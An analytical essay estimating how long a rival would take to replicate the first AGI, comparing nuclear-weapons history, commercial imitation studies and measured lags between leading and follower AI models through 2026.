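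These cases show that a full description was not enough, but they do not show how much of the delay came from missing skills. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce their own plutonium, which would have taken years even for a team with every necessary skill.

The Nth Country Experiment tested only the design stage. In 1964 managers at the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. A third physicist later replaced one of them. The laboratory kept them away from secret material and had them communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions could not give anything away. They completed a design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published records of the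 project, the laboratory concluded that the device, if built, would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The physicists thought it had helped to know that a bomb was possible and to have two decades of published research to read. They were also in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and could use the laboratory's computers. Most importantly, they did not have to build anything. The experiment suggests that a few able people can reconstruct a design once enough related science is public, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases are about turning a design into a working object.

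The equivalent of the paper design for AI is the published research on how to train large models. The unwritten knowledge includes how to keep a long training run stable and how to tell early that it is going wrong. An AI developer can practise these skills on small models in days or weeks, which the builders of the first plutonium plants could not do.

Most countries that could design a nuclear bomb did not build one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By 1995, only six countries had openly tested a bomb. American forecasters overestimated how long a determined rival would need to build a bomb, and later how many other countries would follow.

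### Britain's failed hydrogen bombs

Governments and companies seldom publicise failed attempts, so records of them are rarer than records of first successes. Britain's hydrogen bomb is an exception. The Cabinet approved the project in July 1954, 21 months after the first American test. Britain already had an atomic bomb and could study debris from Soviet tests, but its scientists did not know how to make a hydrogen bomb.

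Britain tested three devices in the Pacific in May and June 1957, in Operation Grapple. The first used the true hydrogen bomb design and exploded with a force of about 300 kilotonnes of TNT, far less than its designers had intended. The second was an unusually large fission bomb, boosted with some fusion fuel, and yielded 720 to 800 kilotonnes. The third was a corrected version of the first but yielded even less, about 200 kilotonnes. In November a further revision produced 1.8 megatonnes, six times the force of the first device and more than the designers had expected.

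Britain succeeded on its third test of a true hydrogen bomb, five years after the United States. Nearly two of those years passed before the government decided to try, and preparation took almost three more. Only about six months, a tenth of the lag, passed between the first failure and the success.

The scientists' predictions improved more slowly than their results. Their first correction made matters worse, and the successful test was stronger than they expected. They did not predict a yield closely until April 1958, with a device of about three megatonnes. An AI developer might likewise produce its first AGI before it understood why that run had worked and earlier ones had not. A second success, even by the same developer, would then be less certain than it seemed after the first.

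The large fission bomb also served as a substitute for a hydrogen bomb. Many people thought the first tests were of a successful hydrogen bomb, and the government neither confirmed nor denied it. A company whose training run fell just short of AGI could similarly let people believe it had succeeded, and rivals might then date the first AGI too early.

Two failed AI attempts would probably take more than six months if each full-scale run took several months and the developer had enough chips for only one at a time. They would probably take less if most failures showed up early in a run. Records of AI training runs are a better guide to how long failed attempts take than nuclear tests are.

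### How quickly companies copy products

Commercial products provide far more cases than weapons do. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the first seller of a new product had the market to itself. Across 46 major innovations in the United States, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, and partly to larger markets, which made entry more worthwhile.

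These intervals are longer than the time needed to copy a product, because they include time in which rivals could have entered but did not think it worth the money. The figures also end in 1986, and the trend may not have continued.

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues came closer to measuring copying itself, using data they obtained in 1981 on 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of these products, and for the other 14 the original companies estimated what imitation would take. On average, imitators needed about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its cost, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator.

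Imitation cost at least as much as innovation for about one product in seven. In many of these cases, long experience with similar products had given the innovator better know-how, which its patents did not reveal. Patents gave limited protection, and rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Patents protected drugs somewhat more, because a chemist could often work out quickly what was in a new medicine. A patent raised the cost of copying by about 30 percent for drugs, but by only about 7 percent in electronics and machinery.

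Some products are as hard to make the second time as the first. Scherer (2015), an economist, writes that a second manufacturer may need as much time and money to develop an airliner as the first did. The atomic bomb was also no quicker to build the second time. The Soviet Union took about 1.2 times as long as the United States, and Britain about 1.6 times as long.

A rival can also start before the original is finished. In a later study, Mansfield asked 100 American companies how fast information leaked. Rivals usually learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something, and they knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year.

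Together these averages give a rough formula. If the original project lasts *T* months, a rival hears of it after *L* months, and copying it then takes the rival 0.7*T* months, the rival finishes *L* − 0.3*T* months after the leader. With a leak after 18 months, the two finish together on a five-year project, but the rival finishes about 14 months later on a one-year project. The formula underestimates the gap on long projects, because nobody can fully copy unfinished work. When projects are short, as AI projects are by industrial standards, the gap depends mostly on how soon the rival hears of the work and starts.

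*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long knowledge took to spread. The most common lag between companies was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's, probably because a company cites a result only after using it, rather than when it first hears about it.

Some leads last a long time. In 2019, Kokotajlo asked readers of an online forum for examples of companies or research groups at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, excluding niches where nobody else wanted to compete. He wanted to know whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual. Readers suggested Google's search engine, the personal computers that Xerox's research centre built in the 1970s, and specialised software for analysing spatial data, whose makers were supposedly more than ten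 years ahead.

None of the replies included statistics, and one warned that an apparent lead may only mean that rivals are waiting to see whether the technology is worth pursuing. Google looks like the closest parallel to AI, because a competitor would need to match its vast computing infrastructure as well as its methods. Xerox lost its advantage when mass production let any business buy computers as good as its own. The examples show that three-year leads can exist in computing, but they came from a search for long leads, so they don't show how common such leads are.

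### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI developer keeps much more of what a rival needs in files than the atomic bomb program did. Soviet spies could steal thousands of pages, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to make plutonium. Stolen training code can run on a rival's own chips with moderate changes. Espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and theft could save an AI developer a larger share of the total time.

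Rival AI companies can also buy from the same suppliers. DuPont needed between 10,000 and 15,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time, and the Soviet Union had to find substitutes for them in a country wrecked by war. American AI companies buy chips from many of the same firms, and those chips can train whatever model the buyer wants.

Employees who change jobs can carry unwritten knowledge between American AI companies, but in practice a barrier limits such moves between the United States and China, as one did between the United States and Britain after 1946. Unwritten knowledge should therefore protect a leader better against a foreign rival than against a domestic one.

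Scarce chips could make the gap longer, as scarce uranium did. The Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium for the United States and Britain, controlled about 97 percent of the world's known supply. Soviet engineers instead used ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the Americans had ore of 50 percent or more. A follower in AI might similarly compensate with large numbers of weaker chips or more efficient algorithms. But a country can find ore by prospecting, whereas the most advanced chips come from factories that take years to build. Chip controls may therefore last longer than the control of uranium did, and they deserve more weight in a forecast about China than in one about a second American company.

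The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Ord concludes that key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. He acknowledges that Soviet intelligence was unusually good, partly because many scientists and officials sympathised with communism. Private companies in peacetime are normally easier to penetrate than a wartime weapons laboratory. But a company with an AGI could give much of its most sensitive work to the AI, so fewer people would know enough to leak the method or take it to a competitor.

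The ratio of the second developer's time to the first's probably carries over to AI better than the number of years, since a training run takes months and a plutonium industry took years. Suppose the first developer took 12 months from choosing its final method to getting an AGI. A rival that had enough chips and started only when it heard the news would need about five months at 40 percent of the original time, eight at Mansfield's average and 14 at the Soviet ratio.

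## How quickly AI systems have been replicated

Several AI landmarks have been matched by a second developer on a known date. None of these systems is generally agreed to be an AGI, but matching them took the same kinds of resources that matching an AGI would. In most of the cases below, a strong developer already doing similar work needed four to seven months. Developers with less money or less interest needed one to two years.

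### GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-documented case, though an old one. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and learned by predicting text, and its final training run cost about $12 million. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers caught up. It drew on nine models, including GPT-3, and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

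DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. Its Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and beat the best earlier results on 81 percent of the tasks DeepMind reported. DeepMind had a head start, since Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the laboratory was already scaling up language models and that GPT-3 added an "organizational push". Cottier considers seven months unusually fast for such a large leap.

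The public could not have measured that gap at the time, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. OpenAI had also delayed publishing GPT-3, by about four months according to Cottier's estimate, so the gap between the two finished models was probably at least 11 months.

Google's researchers took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with a model called PaLM. Google had enough chips and engineers to do it sooner, but Cottier thinks it was less interested in making language models bigger. It caught up quickly once it became more interested.

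Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. It published OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if its benchmark scores were within 2 percent of the original's. OPT-175B barely met this threshold, as its accuracy averaged about 2 percent lower across 14 benchmarks. He calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. With a 1 percent threshold, no copy of GPT-3 would have counted as successful by the time he finished the study.

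Cottier estimates that Meta needed 78 days to go from the start of the project to a trained model, and that OpenAI had needed 92. Meta's time was 85 percent of OpenAI's, somewhat above Mansfield's average for commercial products. But this work took less than three of the 23 months. The other 20 passed before the project began or between the end of training and publication. A forecast that only multiplies the first developer's time by a ratio can therefore be far too short, because it leaves out how long a rival takes to decide to try.

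Waiting made GPT-3 cheaper to copy. The final training run for OPT-175B, Meta's copy, cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost, mostly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

Other companies built models about the size of GPT-3 without trying to copy it exactly. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperClova 12 months after GPT-3, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs finished Jurassic-1-Jumbo around the same time. Inspur and Baidu in China had built theirs by the end of 2021. The capabilities of these models are harder to compare with GPT-3's, because some worked mainly in other languages and their developers published results from different tests. Cottier gives only even odds that HyperClova was as capable as GPT-3.

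Two other projects clearly fell short:

- Huawei and its partners built PanGu-alpha at about the same time as Gopher. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Huawei used only about a sixth as much computation to train it. Cottier is 90 percent confident that it was clearly less capable.
- EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3. It had almost no money, and a cloud company let it use chips for free. By January 2022 it had a model with 20 billion parameters, which it had trained with about a third of GPT-3's computation and which performed worse.

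### Money, skill and publication

Compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, followed by expertise, according to Cottier's research for Rethink Priorities. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries (plausibly 3 to 81 times). Cottier was 85 percent confident that, in the first two years after GPT-3, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million and a serious machine learning effort, or from a partnership that included one.

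A developer could partly make up for a lack of skill with money. Cottier used a simple model to estimate what a team would have needed in 2022. With about $2 million for compute, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs and less efficient training, so four people with two years of experience between them would have been enough.

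OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings, but this saved rivals surprisingly little time and compute. Knowing all the settings cut the compute needed for a copy by about 8 percent. It also saved EleutherAI roughly a month, while the lack of ready-made training code delayed the group by about two months. The same problem delayed Meta by only about two weeks, because it had more engineers and money.

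DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier, they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably such models would improve with size. He found that news of GPT-3's abilities sped up rivals more than any other factor he studied, including free compute and open-source tools. Ord describes a similar effect for the atomic bomb.

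Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have independently made one of those two discoveries about six months later, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. This is a judgement, but it is one of the few published estimates of how long a rival would need without the leader's papers. It suggests that secrecy alone would not have given OpenAI a lead of several years.

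The GPT-3 case may overstate the delay for AGI, because few large AI companies would now wait 18 months out of lack of interest. It may also understate the delay, because these companies now disclose less. In 2022, Cottier gave a 70 percent chance that the leading developers would publish less about their language models, and OpenAI later released important models without describing how it had trained them.

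### Go, proteins and reasoning

DeepMind's rivals had the method behind AlphaGo Zero but not the code. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and DeepMind described how in October 2017. Facebook, which had already written a Go program, released ELF OpenGo less than seven months later, in May 2018. It had trained the program on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks. Nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaGo Zero, so Facebook tested ELF OpenGo against people, and it won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players.

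Volunteers started their own version of AlphaGo Zero, called Leela Zero, within weeks of DeepMind's paper. They used the published method but had far fewer chips than DeepMind. The project's founder estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on an ordinary computer would take 1,700 years, so the volunteers shared the work among many machines. When Facebook's ELF OpenGo came out, it beat Leela Zero in 198 of 200 games. Because the method was public, the two projects differed mostly in compute.

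AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in November 2020, and academics took 19 months to match it. By July 2021, a team at the University of Washington, working partly from DeepMind's talk at the contest, had a system that was almost as accurate. That month DeepMind published its method, the trained weights and the code for running the system, but not the code for training it. A group led from Columbia University then trained a copy from scratch, called OpenFold, which had about the same accuracy as AlphaFold 2. They released it in June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind published the method.

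Rivals matched AlphaFold 3 much faster than they had matched AlphaFold 2. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and at first withheld the code. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which correctly predicted how small molecules attach to proteins in 77 percent of test cases, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. The gap was shorter because many researchers had by then worked with AlphaFold 2 and its copies for years. The gap between the first and second countries to build a bomb had also shrunk from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb.

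OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It released a preview on 12 September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. But it did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a weaker preview of a similar model ten weeks later, and then DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the finished version of o1 scored 79.2 percent. On hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent.

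Unusually, DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One scored each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through many possible next steps. Neither worked well at scale, so DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied doing deliberately. If OpenAI is right, R1 was partly an assisted replication, and an independent one would have taken longer than four months.

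Good test scores also did not make R1 equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but AGI is usually defined by the work it can do, so a rival could match the first AGI on benchmarks some time before it qualified as AGI itself.

### Claude Mythos and its rivals

The clearest landmark of 2026 for timing replication is Claude Mythos Preview's ability in computer security. Anthropic announced the model, the first of its Mythos class, on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Rivals could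 read about its abilities but had little chance to train on its outputs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview almost immediately, even though the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at an earlier stage, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for both models to reveal much difference.

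Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The gap between them is four or five months of progress at the trend's rate. It could be much smaller or larger, since the 90 percent ranges were three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5.

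In May, AISI ran a more realistic comparison using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview would lead by at least that much nearly one time in five even if the two models were equally good. The second range is stronger evidence of a difference, because Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and no model had completed it before.

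It is unclear when another American company first matched Mythos Preview. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a model at this threshold is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, OpenAI caught up in less than five months. But OpenAI defined the threshold itself, and reaching it does not show that Astra would beat Mythos Preview on a shared test.

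The first reports that a Chinese model had matched Mythos were premature. In June, security researchers said that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, equalled Mythos in some bug-finding tasks but still trailed it in other areas, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Finding bugs was a poor test of whether a rival had caught up, because older models could already do it well. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, the code that turns a known weakness into a working attack.

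In July, the British and American governments jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

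Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The lag was thus about four months, or five until the weights were public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The test covered only cyberattacks, and neither model completed the hardest range, so it may have missed a difference between them on the hardest tasks.

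Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had presumably also matched Mythos Preview, about six months after the latter was announced in April. That is close to the usual lag of six to seven months that Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot apparently went from far behind a June model to matching it in about three months, although the testers used different tests in July and December. How much Moonshot learned from American models is not public, so the replication could have been independent or assisted.

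### Two discoveries in cryptography

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) on 5 December suggested an even smaller gap. While testing unreleased models in "recent months", researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cottier had found that such multiple discovery, in which two developers reach the same result independently, played little part in the spread of models like GPT-3. By late 2026, the two leading American companies may have been close enough for it to happen.

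The statement does not give enough detail to tell how close the two companies were. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so one discovery could have come several months before the other. They also did not say whether they found the same weaknesses, or how much of the work their researchers did. One model might have needed expert guidance for a result that the other reached almost alone.

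The two searches may not have been fully independent either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, but rivals now knew that a current model could help find new attacks, and OpenAI may have looked harder as a result.

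### The missing failures

The table gives the main cases. Lags run from the first public announcement or release, and the date for Gopher is when it finished training.

| Original | Match | Lag (months) | How testers judged the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 to 7 | Wins against top professionals |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | Better results on most tasks |
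| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | Within about 2% on 14 benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 | Similar accuracy on proteins |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 | Similar score on one main test |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Similar scores to the finished o1 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Astra, September 2026 | Under 5, if it is a match | OpenAI's own threshold |
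| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 | Similar results on three cyber ranges |

The later lags are shorter, but eight hand-picked pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the tests vary widely in difficulty.

The lags may also be too short as a guide to AGI, because such a table can include only landmarks that someone has already matched. Suppose that rivals match six of ten landmarks after an average of six months, and that nobody has matched the other four after two years. The published lags average six months, but the average for all ten will be more than 13 months even if rivals match the other four immediately.

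Secret successes make replication look slower than it was. DeepMind left Gopher unpublished for a year, and one outside guess is that Anthropic, founded partly by people who had built GPT-3, matched it internally around mid-2021. Failures are even easier to hide. If a company's model falls short of the leader's, the company can quietly abandon the project or sell the model as a cheaper product, and outsiders may never learn that it was trying to match the leader.

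Failed attempts by other teams should lower confidence that a particular rival will succeed, although they do not change the date of the first match. Cottier learned of two more projects related to replicating GPT-3 only because he asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI. Neither had produced a successful copy. If both count as attempts, Meta's was the only one of four to have succeeded by July 2022.

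## Measured gaps between leading and following developers

A list of landmarks that followers have matched leaves out the ones they haven't matched yet. Epoch AI avoids this problem by comparing the best open-weight model with the best model overall on every day of a chosen period, using scores that combine many benchmarks. In most measurements from 2026, by Epoch AI and by American and British government testers, the best open-weight and Chinese models were four to eight months behind the leading American models.

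### From test scores to months

A single benchmark cannot track a lead for long, because it stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the statistics are those of exams, where the chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the question. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability *C* should then score

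1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 would score 27 percent and a model at 155 would score 73 percent. Epoch AI chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale.

The lag is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and became the best open-weight model on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first model to pass that score, with 153.5. The lag was 153 days, or five months.

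Epoch AI normally uses a more lenient rule because the scores are uncertain by several points. It resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. A follower counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. Under this rule, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The average is six months if the follower's score must be strictly higher.

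### The time to reach the leader's present level

For a second success, the follower has to reach the leader's newest level, which can take longer than the lag.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the top model on the index was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so at that rate it would need roughly five more months to catch up. GPT-5.4 Pro was already six weeks old, which makes the total replication gap nearly seven months. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out three months later with a preliminary score of 155.5, closing almost two-thirds of the 6.1-point difference.

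The gap is larger when the leader has just made an unusual jump. In July, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months older. In the same analysis, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. That model would score about 161. Extending the trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Using the steeper trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), gave late December 2026, nearly nine months after it.

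In cybersecurity, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up sooner than trend lines suggested. It matched Mythos 5 in October, about six months after Anthropic announced the slightly weaker Mythos Preview. Trend lines can therefore overestimate the lag, at least for a single skill. But if the first AGI comes from a sudden jump, the second will probably take longer to follow than the usual lag suggests.

### The measurements of 2026

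Epoch AI earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than its newer figure of four months. It found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Chinese lag is longer, probably in part because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

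The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the follower solves half of a set of tasks, the leader would solve about 91 percent.

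In July, the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), GLM-5.2 was closest to a model released 4.3 months earlier on 70 tests of narrow skills. On a cyber range, which requires a complete attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AGI would have to complete long tasks, so the longer lag is probably the better guide.

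Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured something closer to the replication gap. They divided recent history into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to beat the first important closed model of each. For the reasoning-model era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. For the agent era, it took 4.8 months to beat Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to beat GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but they base this on only three eras, which they defined in hindsight.

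The measured gap also depends on which benchmarks are used. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on some well-known benchmarks after four months, but it was still 12 points behind on the four that Cloutier and colleagues chose. An updated version closed that gap another four months later.

| Measured by | Follower | Test | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese models | ECI | 7 on average |
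| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Government test suite | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Government test suite | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open-weight models | Four agent benchmarks | 4.8 to 6 |
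| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

In July, some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that America's lead over China was nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of designing web pages and other software interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, more cautiously thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

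By late November, expectations had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. One possible cause is losing access to computing power abroad. If that happens, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

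A follower's lag grows by a month for every month that it releases nothing while the leader keeps advancing. Its average lag is therefore the lag on release day plus half the time between releases. Doubling the interval from six months to 12 adds three months to the average, so a six-month lag would become nine. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. A nine-month lag would also be within the range already measured, since CAISI measured eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Epoch AI found lags as long as 14.

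### Why the results differ

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, used data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models lag behind leading models. On the company's Intelligence Index, open-weight models had been catching up steadily since mid-2024, and a straight line fitted to the lags reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 of the company's measures, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

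Coding explains most of the difference. Open-weight models' lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most other measures. The 18 measures include four composite indices as well as individual tests, so they overlap and are weaker evidence than 18 separate measures would be. But the predicted date has passed, and the flat line looks closer to the truth. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a model from June, in cybersecurity.

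Kimi K3 showed the same unevenness. According to scaling01, it equalled the best American model at writing fast code for AI chips but did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on very hard mathematics problems. The Intelligence Index, 58 percent of which is agent tasks and short coding problems, put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. An AGI would need to be good at nearly all mental work, so a follower's weakest subjects could determine when it reached AGI.

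Developers can also train for particular tests. Cloutier and colleagues write that a company can build practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. They preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own benchmarks. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the developers have not seen. Epoch AI's lags may therefore be too short.

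Small samples can distort results in either direction. For example, CAISI points out that Kimi K3's poor result in the American and British cyber test was based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

Release dates understate the lead when the leading developer holds back a finished model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a related model, Fable 5, in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos Preview's training ended, and that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. If a leader waited 114 days to release its model and a follower released at once, a five-month lag between the releases would mean a true lag of almost nine months.

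### Gaps between American companies

The most capable American companies are much closer to one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index from 18 November 2025 with 153.5 points, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a point of each other. Google then took the lead on 19 February, and OpenAI took it back two weeks later. Meta was further behind, and its Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April, a level the leaders had passed two months earlier.

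These differences of a point or less are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order means little. Three weeks is too short for a company to copy a rival's method and train its own model, so the second company must already have been working on its model when the first one came out. If AGI arrives in the same way, the replication gap between two American companies will depend mainly on how their training schedules line up.

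A company that misses one cycle would not wait long for the next. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average during the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the early era of scaling.

A sudden jump could still open a wider gap. By late May, no rival had publicly released a model that matched Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161.

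### What keeps followers close

Followers stay close despite having far less computing power, so factors other than compute must make up for much of the difference. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that.

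Published research lets followers skip ideas that did not work for others. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out some of the method themselves.

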